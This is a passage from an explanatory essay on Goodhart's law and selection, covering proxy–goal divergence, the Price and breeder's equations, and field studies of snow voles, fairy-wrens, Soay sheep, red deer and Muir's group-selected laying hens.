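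Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, but according to Manheim and Garrabrant, causal effects require an intervention. Garrabrant's test for a causal effect is whether it goes away when one samples a world in which the proxy is high instead of making it high. Choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs doesn't change how any of them performs, so Garrabrant sees no risk of a causal effect there. Manheim and Garrabrant also consider a regulator who believes that the metric causes the goal when the two only share a cause. If this regulator only selects, the mistake can make regressional and extremal effects worse, but it doesn't produce a causal one.

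They are less consistent about whether a causal effect requires a mistake. In their paper's example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, which then slow the wind and invalidate the model. The paper holds that this can happen without any misunderstanding. But Manheim's follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, describes causal effects as always a mistake of understanding. In its example, people remove crop-eating birds and overlook that the birds also eat other pests.

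Mateusz, in an essay for the think tank Convergence Analysis, traces all Goodhart problems to misunderstood causal relationships between an intervention, a target and a measurement. On this view, an intervention cannot alter a complete causal diagram, and only seems to when the diagram omits something, such as the effect of windmills on wind. Mateusz sorts the errors into three groups: structure (which arrows exist), function (how an effect depends on its causes) and randomness (how the chance factors vary). Causal Goodhart effects are then errors of structure, extremal effects are errors of function, and adversarial effects are cases in which the environment has changed between learning and acting.

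Regressional effects fit Mateusz's account less well. Mateusz attributes them to an intervention that affects the measurement by a route that bypasses the target. This describes the leaked exam but not the archery club, where nobody influences the luck. Mateusz's definition of failure also requires that people see afterwards that they should have acted differently. The club may not meet that definition, because sending the top scorer was still the best choice. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category.

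The last objection has some merit, because an adversary may intervene, select or both. According to a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. The breeders intervened on an extra cause of the metric. Players who lie about their height intervene on the metric itself. But an agent can also do damage just by choosing which candidates to put forward.

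Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, conclude that a model that learns on a causal structure without taking it into account will make the proxy and the goal diverge. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade adapted from earlier work. All their diagrams contain covariates, the measurements from which the model learns, and some also contain hidden variables.

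Covariates matter because a model that selects on a predicted metric uses only the part of the metric that the covariates can predict. Suppose a university predicts exam marks from the school a pupil attends. If the schools teach equally well but some of them leaked the questions, the predicted mark contains no information about knowledge, even though the real mark correlates with it at 0.6. The university therefore admits pupils from the schools with leaks. Nobody has intervened, so Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call this a regressional effect made worse by an ignored cause.

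### When only part of the metric is copied

Cumulative selection, which Manheim and Garrabrant leave out of their models, is the case in which their line between selecting and intervening is hardest to draw, as an artificial example shows. Suppose the dairy farmer wants healthy cows but selects on milk yield, because yield is easier to measure. Good pasture, X, raises both yield and health. An inherited tendency to draw on body reserves, A, raises yield but harms health. With everything measured as a deviation from the herd's average,

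M = X + A and G = X − 2A,

where M is yield and G is health. X and A are independent, with variances of 4 and 1. The variance of yield is then 4 + 1 = 5, the variance of health is 4 + 4 = 8, and their covariance is 4 − 2 = 2. The correlation is 2/√40, or about 0.32, so yield is a weak but honest guide to health.

The farmer picks parents whose yield averages 2 more than the herd's. Pasture accounts for four fifths of the variance in yield, so it contributes 1.6 of this difference, and the inherited tendency contributes the other 0.4. Their average health is therefore 1.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 above the herd's. If the farmer only wants some healthy cows to sell, she has chosen well.

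Now she breeds from them. We assume that the bulls carry as much of the tendency as the chosen cows, calves inherit the average of their parents' A, and she assigns fields to the calves at random. The calves' A is 0.4 above the old average and their X is back at zero, so their yield is 0.4 higher than the original herd's and their health is 0.8 lower. The next table shows what happens if she repeats this with the same selection differential (the difference in yield between the chosen parents and the whole herd) and the variances don't change.

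| Generation | Yield of herd | Health of herd | Health of chosen parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +1.2 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| 10 | +4.0 | −8.0 | −7.2 |

In every generation, the chosen cows are healthier than the rest of the herd, and yield and health still correlate at 0.32. A farmer who compared the chosen cows with the others would conclude each year that her method was working. She would discover the decline only by comparing generations. Something similar seems to have happened in a wild population of snow voles, where heavier animals left more descendants while the inherited part of body mass declined.

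Suppose a geneticist had instead edited the genes of an unselected herd to raise A by 0.4. Yield would have risen by 0.4 and health would have fallen by 0.8, as in the calves. Improving the pasture by 0.4 would have raised both yield and health by 0.4. So although the farmer only chose which animals to breed, selection over generations acts like an intervention on whatever the process copies.

Garrabrant's test therefore gives the right answer for the parents but the wrong one for the calves. The parents are a sample of cows with a high proxy, and they are healthier than average. Breeding from them harms the next generation through a correlation that was harmless among the parents. Manheim and Garrabrant could keep their rule by counting breeding as an intervention. This seems fair, since the farmer decides which genes the next herd carries, but then a search program that copies its winners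 would also count as intervening.

The outcome depends on how much of the advantage in pasture the calves keep. If they grazed their mothers' fields and kept all of it, their health would be 0.8 above the original average, like their parents'. If they kept half, the gain from pasture would cancel the loss from the inherited tendency.

More generally, let health be X − kA, and let S be the selection differential. The change in health is

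S(σ_X² − kσ_A²) / (σ_X² + σ_A²) for the parents and −kSσ_A² / (σ_X² + σ_A²) for the calves.

These have opposite signs when k is between zero and σ_X²/σ_A², which is 4 in this herd. If the pasture varied more from field to field, tendencies that do even more harm could spread while the parents still looked healthier than average.

### Fisher's average effect

Geneticists have long separated what selection transmits from everything else that changes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces this idea to Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and one of the founders of population genetics. Frank starts from a simple identity. If a quantity z is the product of b and x, its change is

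Δz = bΔx + x′Δb,

where x′ is the new value of x. The first term is the change in x with b held constant, and the second contains the change in b. For the herd, let x be the average of A and b its effect on health, which is −2. In the first generation, Δx is 0.4 and b doesn't change, so the average health changes by −0.8. If next year's feed made the tendency less harmful, that would appear in the second term. With more genes, each has its own b and x, and a constant term allows for a general improvement in pasture.

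Selection changes the frequencies of genes, which pass directly to the next generation. It also changes how often particular combinations of genes occur, but mating and recombination reshuffle those combinations. Fisher counted only the change in gene frequencies as the direct effect of natural selection. Frank reports that many authors find this separation misleading, because the effect of one gene usually depends on other genes, whose frequencies selection is also changing. He sees value in both positions, because the separation cannot be used to predict a population's total evolutionary change but does isolate what selection contributed.

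Fisher used two averages for each gene. The average excess is the amount by which carriers of the gene out-reproduce the population, for whatever reason. The average effect is the change that would follow, on average, from substituting the gene for its alternative. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (Lee and Chow, 2013) argues that Fisher meant these to distinguish correlation from causation. A gene's average excess determines how fast it spreads, and its average effect determines how its spread changes the population. Suppose a gene has no effect, but happens to be common among the cows on the best field. A farmer who selects on yield will spread the gene through the herd, but its spread won't change the herd's yield or health.

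*Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* describes two thought experiments that would measure a gene's average effect. (A GWAS is a search for statistical associations between genes and traits.) In one, researchers reassign the variants of a gene at random among individuals, regardless of their environments and their other genes, as in a clinical trial. In the other, they change one variant of the gene to the other in a reproductive cell, as if by gene editing. Both remove any accidental link between the gene and good pasture. Breeders need the same kind of information. In *The causal meaning of genomic predictors*, Valente, Morota and colleagues (2013) stress that the "additive genetic effect" breeders estimate is a causal quantity and not merely a statistical association.

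A gene's average effect depends on the population. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* explains that the effect of substituting one gene for another can depend on the animal's other copy. Suppose that animals with no copies of a variant score 0 on some trait, those with one copy score 3 and those with two score 4. The first copy adds 3 and the second adds 1. If mating is random and the variant makes up 10% of all copies of the gene, its average effect is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Once selection has raised its frequency to 90%, its average effect is 1.2.

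Garrabrant suggests using statistics to check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it. Manheim replies that even randomised trials cannot reveal the causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors, and ten on-or-off factors have 1,024 combinations. One randomised trial can estimate the average effect of one change in the current population, so Manheim's objection is too strong if that is all someone wants to know. But it is justified for repeated selection, which keeps changing the population in which the trial took place.

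### Misleading patterns among the winners

Selection creates correlations that did not exist before, so studying the best cows to see what they have in common, as the X and A example might suggest, can badly mislead us about causes.

Suppose 100 people apply to a drama school. Half can sing and half can act, and the two abilities are independent, so 25 can do both, 25 can only sing, 25 can only act and 25 can do neither. The school gives one point for each ability and admits everyone with at least one point. Half of the 50 admitted singers can act, but all 25 admitted non-singers can, because they would not have got in otherwise. A visitor who met only the students might wrongly conclude that learning to sing makes people worse at acting.

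In the causal diagram, singing and acting both point to the score, which makes the score a collider. Two independent causes of a score become negatively correlated among those who pass a threshold, because a candidate who is weak in one usually has to be strong in the other to pass. The same happens in the dairy herd, where pasture and the inherited tendency are independent until the farmer selects on their sum.

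| Cows included | Correlation between pasture and inherited tendency |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top 50% by yield | −0.39 |
| Top 10% | −0.63 |
| Top 1% | −0.76 |

Among cows with exactly the same yield, the correlation would be −1.

A vet who examined only the top 10% would misjudge the causes of health. In the whole herd, one more unit of pasture goes with one more unit of health. Among the top 10%, it goes with two more units of health, because cows on better pasture also have less of the harmful tendency. The tendency appears to reduce health by 2.8 units instead of 2. Measuring both causes in every cow would correct these errors, but measuring only one would not, however many top cows the vet examined.

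As in the archery club, the metric also loses much of its apparent connection with the goal. Yield and health correlate at 0.32 in the whole herd and at only 0.10 among the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive a general approximation for normal variables,

Corr(G, M | M > m) ≈ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²)),

where a and b are the variances of the goal and the error, c is their covariance and m is a high threshold. For this herd it gives about 0.75/m, so doubling an already high threshold roughly halves the correlation. Only when the goal and the error are almost perfectly correlated can the metric's correlation with the goal remain close to one at a high threshold. Someone who looked only at elite cows might well decide that yield has nothing to do with health.

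Selection can also create a correlation that another party exploits. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a regulator, whose metric is M_R = G_R + X, and an agent, whose metric is M_A = G_A · X. Suppose a city council funds building projects according to their estimated benefit, which is the true benefit G_R plus an error X. A builder cares about profit, G_A, and proposes the projects for which profit multiplied by the council's error is highest. If the error averages zero and is independent of profit, this product is uncorrelated with profit across all possible projects. But the council mostly funds projects whose benefits it has overestimated, and among those, a larger product usually means a larger profit. If the variables are normal, G_R and X have equal variances, and profit averages zero, the correlation between the product and profit rises to about 0.85 among the 10% of projects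 with the highest estimates. The product is also high for loss-making projects with underestimated benefits, but the council rarely funds those.

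## How can we tell which trait natural selection favours?

A dairy farmer knows which measure she selects on because she chose it. No one makes that choice for wild animals, and although biologists can see which ones survive and breed, the survivors usually differ from the rest in many ways at once. A heavy vole may also be older and better fed than a light one and have fewer parasites, and perhaps only one of these differences helped it survive.

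### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the American philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the problem with his young son's toy (quoted on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with smaller holes in the lower discs. When a child shakes the cylinder, each ball drops until it reaches a disc whose holes are too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. *From Toys to Games*, an essay on natural selection as a filter, describes how the balls also differ in colour. Suppose that all the smallest balls are green. In Sober's terms, there is selection of green balls but selection for smallness, because a ball's size determines how far it drops, whatever its colour.

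The same problem arises in living things because one gene often affects several traits. The philosopher Rafael Ventura discusses ebony fruit flies, which are dark and have an irregular rhythm of movement. If dark flies survive better in dark surroundings, the irregular rhythm will spread along with the colour, even though it doesn't benefit the flies.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini used cases like this to argue against the theory of natural selection. According to Sober's *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), their argument starts from the claim that when two traits are perfectly correlated in a population, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. They objected that the theory gives us no way to tell favoured traits from free-riders. They did not deny that the two differ, as Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Sober on Natural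 Selection and Laws on Bloggingheads TV* (2010) points out.

Fodor had made a similar argument on his own, and *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) sets out its steps. "There was selection for dark colour" can be true while "there was selection for an irregular rhythm" is false, even if every dark fly has the irregular rhythm. Fodor thought this difference could only come from an agent who has one of the traits in mind when choosing, or from laws about which traits make an organism fitter. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor doubted that there are such laws, because whether a dark colour helps a fly depends on where it lives.

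Another philosopher, Peter Godfrey-Smith, replied that no laws are necessary. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), he holds that there is selection for a trait if it contributes to reproductive success, and that experiments can show whether it does. A researcher could dye pale flies that have a normal rhythm and see whether they survive as well as the ebony ones. The result would hold only for those surroundings, but a claim about selection in one population requires nothing more.

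Godfrey-Smith's reply seems right about what makes a claim of selection true, but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have a point about the limits of observation. If every dark fly has an irregular rhythm and no pale fly does, observing the flies as they are can't show which trait selection favours. An experiment can, by creating the missing combinations, such as dark flies with a regular rhythm. Nobody can run that experiment for a trait that spread millions of years ago, so the answer may stay unknown.

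### From the Price equation to the breeder's equation

Most field biologists cannot run such experiments either. They have records of which animals left offspring, and they use them to estimate how selection will change a trait. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory, published a general formula for such changes in 1970. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly shortened, it is

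Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, z̄ is its population average, and Δz is the difference in z between a parent and the average of its offspring. The parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number.

The formula follows from counting offspring. A parent with twice the average number of offspring counts twice in the next generation, so the offspring's average is E[w(z + Δz)]. Subtracting the parents' average leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z. Gardner calls this covariance the selection term and E(wΔz) the transmission term.

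Four plants show how the terms work. They are genetically identical and pollinate themselves, two grow on clean soil and two on soil that contains lead, and their seeds scatter evenly over both soils. The lead stunts the plants and also reduces the number of seedlings they leave. (This simplifies an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*.)

| Parents | Height (z) | Seedlings per plant | Relative fitness (w) | Average height of seedlings when grown | Δz |
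|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two on clean soil | 30 cm | 3 | 1.5 | 25 cm | −5 cm |
| Two on soil with lead | 20 cm | 1 | 0.5 | 25 cm | +5 cm |

The covariance of fitness and height is +2.5 cm, because the tall plants left more seedlings. The transmission term is −2.5 cm, because the seedlings do not inherit the soil, so the total change is zero. Someone who measured only the parents would see a strong advantage for tall plants and might expect taller seedlings.

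The Price equation is true of any population because it follows from the definitions of its terms, so it makes no predictions. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison, but replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. In his view, the equation is useful because it defines selection in general.

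To forecast evolution, biologists apply the selection term to breeding values. An animal's breeding value, a, is the part of its trait that its genes pass on additively to its offspring. The change that selection causes in the trait's average from one generation to the next is then

R = Cov(a, w),

which biologists call the Robertson–Price identity. Alan Robertson, a geneticist, derived it independently while he was working on animal breeding. In the example of the four plants, the breeding values are all the same, so the covariance is zero and the forecast is correct.

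Researchers can't observe a breeding value directly, but they can estimate it from a pedigree. If heavy animals tend to have heavy half-sisters, even when the half-sisters grew up elsewhere with different mothers and different food, some of the variation in weight is genetic. If those half-sisters also tend to leave many offspring, the genes that make animals heavy are associated with high fitness. Statisticians combine thousands of these comparisons using a method called the animal model.

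Breeders have long used a simpler formula that needs less information. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S,

where S is the selection differential and h² is the trait's heritability, the share of its variance that comes from differences in breeding value. If a shepherd breeds from sheep that weigh 5 kg more than the flock's average, and the heritability of weight is 0.4, he can expect the lambs to grow up 2 kg heavier than the flock. In a wild population, S is the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, Cov(w, z), so a biologist can calculate it from weights and offspring counts.

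### When does the breeder's equation hold?

The breeder's equation and the Robertson–Price identity give the same answer if the trait itself causes the differences in fitness. To see why, write an animal's weight as z = a + e, where e is everything that is not its breeding value, and assume that a and e are independent. Suppose that each extra unit of weight raises fitness by β and that nothing else connects weight with fitness. Then

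Cov(a, w) = βV_A and S = Cov(z, w) = βV_P,

where V_A is the variance of breeding values and V_P is the total variance of the trait. Since h² is V_A / V_P, the first covariance equals h²S.

Now let food, F, also vary. It makes animals heavier, which adds to e, and each unit of it raises fitness by γ in some way that does not depend on weight. If food is unrelated to breeding values, Cov(a, w) is still βV_A. But the selection differential grows to

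S = βV_P + γCov(F, z),

so the forecast h²S is too high by h²γCov(F, z). If weight has no effect on fitness at all, β is zero and the whole forecast is an error. This is the mistake of the biologist with the well-fed birds. High heritability does not protect against it. In fact, it makes the error larger.

Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson (2010), in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies*, argue that natural populations are likely to violate the equation's causal assumptions seriously. For a single trait, the equation requires that no correlated trait also affects fitness. The version for several traits is R = GP⁻¹S, where R and S are lists with one entry per trait, P holds the variances and covariances of the traits as measured, and G holds the genetic ones. This version separates the traits' effects on fitness, but only if researchers have measured every relevant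 trait. Morrissey and colleagues recommend the Robertson–Price identity because it needs fewer assumptions.

A breeder can tell which trait is being selected more easily than a field biologist can. When a shepherd picks sheep by weight, weight is the reason some breed and others do not. The equation also gives the right gain in yield for the constructed dairy herd, although the farmer can't learn anything from it about the cows' health.

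Field biologists can check the assumption by comparing two gradients. A selection gradient is the change in relative fitness that goes with one more unit of the trait. The phenotypic gradient uses the trait as measured, and the genetic gradient uses breeding values:

β_P = Cov(z, w) / V_P and β_A = Cov(a, w) / V_A.

If the trait is associated with fitness only because it affects fitness, an extra gram changes fitness by the same amount whether it comes from genes or from food, so the two gradients, β_P and β_A, are equal. If β_P is positive and β_A is close to zero, food or something else in the environment may raise both the trait and fitness. Alternatively, the trait may raise fitness, while the genes behind it also affect a second trait that lowers fitness by about as much.

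Equal gradients do not prove a simple causal explanation, although unequal gradients are evidence against one. The test can separate the effects of genes from those of surroundings, but it cannot separate two traits that always occur together. In Sober's toy, colour and size are perfectly correlated, so the gradients for greenness would be just as equal as those for smallness.

Even a genetic covariance can arise without selection, because a gene with no effect can spread by chance, like the gene that happened to be common among the cows on the best field. Biologists call this genetic drift, and they have to rule it out in small populations.

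### Snow voles in the Swiss Alps

In *Bigger Is Fitter?*, Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017) applied these methods to snow voles, small rodents that live among loose rocks about 2,000 metres up in the Swiss Alps. The voles avoid the forest, cliffs and meadows around the site, so the researchers could follow almost the whole population. Between 2006 and 2014 they caught 937 voles a total of 3,382 times, weighed them, and used DNA from small ear samples to work out which voles were parents of which. They measured a vole's fitness as the number of offspring it had in its lifetime, relative to others of the same sex born in the same year.

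Heavier voles survived better and had more offspring. The selection differential was 0.86 g, compared with an average adult weight of 41.7 g, and the heritability of body mass was 0.21. The breeder's equation therefore gives a gain of 0.21 × 0.86, or about 0.18 g, per generation of about 1.2 years. After accounting for the uncertainty of each estimate, Bonnet and colleagues predicted a gain of 0.17 g a year.

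| Annual change in body mass | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the breeder's equation | +0.17 g | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Observed change in average mass | +0.08 g | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Genetic change, from the Robertson–Price identity | −0.29 g | −0.55 to −0.07 |
| Genetic change, from the trend in estimated breeding values | −0.07 g | −0.16 to 0.01 |

The average vole became at most slightly heavier, but the genetic part of body mass seems to have declined. The evidence for this decline is good, and it is stronger in the Robertson–Price estimate, whose interval excludes zero. Bonnet and colleagues also found that drift alone was unlikely to explain the decline. The trend in breeding values is weaker and could be zero, but errors in estimated breeding values tend to pull it towards the change in measured weight, which here means towards zero.

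We can use the published figures to estimate roughly what each part of body mass contributed. A decline of 0.29 g a year is about 0.35 g per generation, so the genetic covariance with fitness is −0.35 g. The total covariance is +0.86 g, so the non-genetic part must contribute about +1.21 g.

| Part of body mass | Variance (g²) | Covariance with relative fitness (g) | Gradient (per gram) |
|---|---|---|---|
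| Genetic | 4.34 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Non-genetic | 16.33 | +1.21 | +0.07 |
| Total, as measured | 20.67 | +0.86 | +0.04 |

An extra gram of body mass went with about 7% more offspring than average when it came from a vole's environment, but about 8% fewer when it came from its genes. The gradient for measured mass is the average of these two effects, weighted by the genetic and environmental shares of the variance in mass: 0.21 × (−0.08) + 0.79 × 0.07 ≈ 0.04. It is positive only because most of the variation in mass is not genetic. The breeder's equation applies this average to the genes, so it predicts change in the wrong direction.

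Good conditions could explain the positive non-genetic covariance, since plenty of food or a lack of parasites would make a vole heavy and also help it to survive and breed. The age at which researchers weigh young voles adds to the confusion. Young voles leave the burrow at about three weeks old, weighing 12 to 20 g, and can reach 50 g by the end of the season. A vole first caught late in the summer is therefore heavier than one caught early, and it also has a shorter time to survive before the next count. Kruuk (2017), in *A new explanation for unexpected evolution in body size*, a short guide to the study for general readers, describes age at weighing as a "missing" trait that makes selection for large size appear where there may be none.

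It is harder to explain why genes for high body mass should reduce fitness. Bonnet and colleagues first looked for another body measurement on which selection might be acting in the opposite direction. Body length and tail length both had positive genetic correlations with mass, but adding them to the breeder's equation hardly changed the forecast. They also found no sign that parents with genes for large young had fewer young. When they divided fitness into its components, they found the negative genetic covariance only in the survival of young voles over the winter.

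They then proposed that selection acts on the time a vole needs to grow. Voles grow at similar rates, so those that will become large adults take longer to finish growing. Breeding starts on average 40 days after the snow melts, and a vole that is still growing when the snow returns may be more likely to die. If so, genes for a large adult size would be dangerous in years with short summers, especially for voles born late.

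Several findings fit this. The snow-free season was shorter from 2008 to 2014 than in the preceding seven years. Bonnet and colleagues estimated each young vole's adult mass from its growth, and found no selection on it in 2006 and 2007 but selection for lower adult mass in later years. This selection was stronger on voles born closer to the first snowfall. Voles born in 2013 also had an estimated adult mass about 1 g lower than those born in 2006.

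Bonnet and colleagues call this scenario "in part speculative". Snow voles spend much of their lives under rocks or snow, and the researchers could not experiment on them in the wild. They do not rule out another cause for the selection they identified. Their estimate of genetic change is more reliable because it doesn't depend on why some genes did better than others.

If the scenario is right, there has been selection of light voles but selection for fast development. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting next year's genetic change, because the genetic covariance includes the effects of development time even if nobody has measured it. It does matter if the summers become longer, because large voles would then have time to finish growing and the genetic decline should stop.

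Genes whose carriers left more descendants became more common, so evolution did not fail here. If the proposed explanation is correct, the change helped young voles survive the winter. But body mass would have misled a forecaster who tried to predict the next generation by using the success of heavy animals as a proxy for the success of the genes that make them heavy.

Average mass did not fall even though its genetic part did, so the non-genetic part must have increased. Bonnet and colleagues do not know why, but the population shrank during the study, which may have left more food for each vole. A biologist who compared only average mass would have seen little change and might have concluded that the population was not evolving.

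### Fairy-wrens and Soay sheep

Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, asked the narrower question of whether heavy nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, are more likely to survive because they are heavy. Their data covered 3,808 nestlings from 1,472 nests in and around the botanic gardens in Canberra, over 26 breeding seasons. Field workers weighed the nestlings five to eight days after hatching and recorded which ones were still alive four weeks after leaving the nest (about 60%).

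In 85% of the species' nests, at least one chick has a father from outside the pair, so nestlings that share food and shelter often differ in how closely they are related. This makes it easier to separate the effects of genes from those of the nest. Genetic differences accounted for 17% of the variance in nestling mass, and differences between nests for 43%.

Heavier nestlings survived more often. The phenotypic gradient was 0.108 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.187), so a nestling one standard deviation heavier than another had a relative survival about 11 percentage points higher. The genetic gradient was −0.025 (−0.19 to 0.107), which is indistinguishable from zero. With a heritability of 0.17, the breeder's equation would give a gain in mass of about 0.018 standard deviations from this period of mortality, while the genetic estimate would give a loss of about 0.004.

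These results are less decisive than those for the voles, because the interval for the difference between the two gradients just includes zero (estimate 0.133, interval −0.017 to 0.316). The model's estimated probability that the phenotypic gradient is larger is about 96%. The data therefore do not show that heavy nestlings are genetically worse off, and mass may still have a small causal benefit.

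Hajduk and colleagues think that timing explains much of the association. Survival tended to be high in fortnights when nestlings were heavy, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two effects across fortnights and 0.56 across years. Good weather or plentiful insects could increase both mass and survival, although the researchers did not identify the cause. They also warn against applying the result to every species. Where many young animals starve, body mass may well be a cause of survival.

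The study covered only the period between leaving the nest and independence, so it does not measure selection over a whole lifetime. But the short period also helps, because a bird's breeding value for nestling mass cannot change during those weeks. The transmission term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and the covariance gives the whole genetic change for the period.

Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, had earlier compared the two forecasting methods in Soay sheep on the Scottish island of Hirta, using lifetime breeding success as the measure of fitness. The table shows the predicted change per generation, with standard errors.

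| Trait | Breeder's equation | Robertson–Price identity |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | +0.57 ± 0.25 kg | −0.01 ± 0.41 kg |
| Hind leg length | +1.58 ± 0.53 mm | −1.09 ± 1.28 mm |
| Horn length in males | +12.2 ± 5.3 mm | +12.6 ± 9.1 mm |

For weight and leg length, a test of the gradients rejected the assumption that the trait alone causes its association with fitness, though only narrowly for weight (p = 0.048). The sheep had become smaller during the study, partly for non-genetic reasons. For horn length, the two methods agreed and the test found no difference. So the breeder's equation can work in the wild, and a heritable trait that correlates with fitness may itself be under selection.

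Measuring more traits did not reliably improve the forecasts. When Morrissey and colleagues applied the breeder's equation to several traits at once, the forecast for horn length fell to 5.5 mm, further from the genetic estimate than the forecast based on horns alone. They suspect that the mistaken estimate of selection on legs distorted the forecast for horns, because genes for longer legs tended to go with shorter horns.

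### What makes a selection estimate causal?

Frank derives the Price equation from the same product rule as Fisher's theorem, and describes the corresponding split of a regression as "purely a description of change with no explicit causal meaning". To read the split causally, we must also assume something about what would happen if one part changed and the rest stayed the same. The negative genetic covariance in the voles therefore describes well how the population changed, but we need further evidence to claim that short summers caused the change.

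Many studies have no pedigree, and so no breeding values to compare. *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, a recent preprint by Dobson, Pick and colleagues, proposes a way to extend the gradient test to such data. It requires repeated measurements of the same animals, which let researchers ask three questions about a trait such as the weight of a stag's antlers. Do stags with heavier antlers sire more calves than other stags? Does the same stag sire more calves in years when its antlers are heavier than usual? Do stags as a group sire more calves in years when antlers are heavy? If antler weight causes stags to sire more calves, all three comparisons should give the same gradient.

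Competition between animals is an exception. Suppose the stag with the heaviest antlers wins the fight, however heavy they are. If every stag grows heavier antlers one year, none gains an advantage and the number of calves stays the same, so the gradient between years is zero even though antlers decide who wins. Biologists call this soft selection, unlike hard selection, where an animal's success depends only on its own trait. Measurement error can also lower the gradient within individuals, because some of the apparent change from year to year is noise.

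Dobson and colleagues tried the method on red deer from the Isle of Rum in Scotland, with data from 1974 to 2020. Stags regrow their antlers every year and use them to fight over groups of females. An ordinary regression of annual breeding success on antler weight gave a gradient of 0.51 per standard deviation.

| Comparison | Gradient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between stags | 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
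| Within the same stag | 0.46 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| Between years | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.51 |

This pattern suggests that heavy antlers help stags to breed and that selection is soft, although the gradients within stags and between years did not clearly differ. The researchers also had a pedigree, which let them take the analysis further.

The Rum deer do have a pedigree, but using it made the answer less clear. Dobson and colleagues divided the lasting differences between stags into genetic and non-genetic parts. The genetic gradient was only 0.11 (−0.35 to 0.57), while the non-genetic gradient was 0.94 (0.57 to 1.30). So stags with heavy antlers sired more calves mainly when the extra weight came from something other than their genes.

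Dobson and colleagues offer two explanations. Heavy antlers may help a stag win, while the genes that produce them also have a harmful effect that cancels the benefit. In that case, the lasting non-genetic gradient also seems too high, perhaps because some stags live in better conditions throughout their lives. Alternatively, antlers may contribute little to winning, and stags in good condition both grow heavy antlers and win fights. Condition could vary between stags and from year to year in the same stag, which would explain why the comparison within stags gave a positive gradient. An experiment that changed antler weight without changing the stags' condition could help decide between these explanations.

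## What happens when breeders or mates select on a visible trait?

Among the snow voles, genes for high body mass became rarer even though heavy voles did well. Breeders of farm animals rarely have that problem, but the trait they select can change in a way that harms the goal they selected it for. The clearest experiments are on laying hens, where the metric is the number of eggs one hen lays and the goal is the total number the flock lays.

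### Muir's caged hens

Hens that share a cage peck at one another, sometimes until a bird dies. Egg producers limit the damage by trimming the birds' beaks and dimming the lights. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an attempt to solve the problem by breeding. The experiment began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. Muir housed each cock's offspring together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on how well its members survived and laid. He also maintained an unselected line, whose hens each lived in their own cage.

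| Group-selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 days of a living hen | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Days survived doubled, while the rate of laying rose by about 30%. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. By the sixth, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens kept alone (9.1%).

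These figures cannot show whether better care over the years also reduced deaths, because Muir kept the unselected hens only in single cages. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper of the same title, later included unselected birds in shared cages. They put three stocks with untrimmed beaks into both single cages and cages of twelve: the group-selected line, the unselected control, and a commercial strain from the same original stock, which its breeding company had continued to select for productivity in single-bird cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) summarise the results in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*.

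| Stock | Basis of selection | Egg production, one hen per cage | Egg production, twelve per cage | Deaths by 58 weeks of age, twelve per cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Output of hens housed alone | Highest | Below the group-selected line | 89% |
| Control | None | Lowest | Below the group-selected line | 54% |
| Group-selected | Survival and output of whole families | Middle | Highest | 20% |

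The company's selection produced the hens that laid the most when they lived alone, but most of them died in shared cages. The group-selected hens also survived hot weather better than the other two stocks, although nobody had selected them for that.

The drop from 54% mortality in the control to 20% in the group-selected line is good evidence for selecting whole families, because the group-selected line descended from the control. The commercial strain's higher mortality, 89%, is weaker evidence against selecting individuals, because Muir did not select that strain in parallel and many years of commercial breeding may have changed it in other ways too. The 89% figure is also not the death rate on farms, since the experiment used full light and left beaks untrimmed so that pecking would go unchecked.

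### How the best layer can lower the output of the cage

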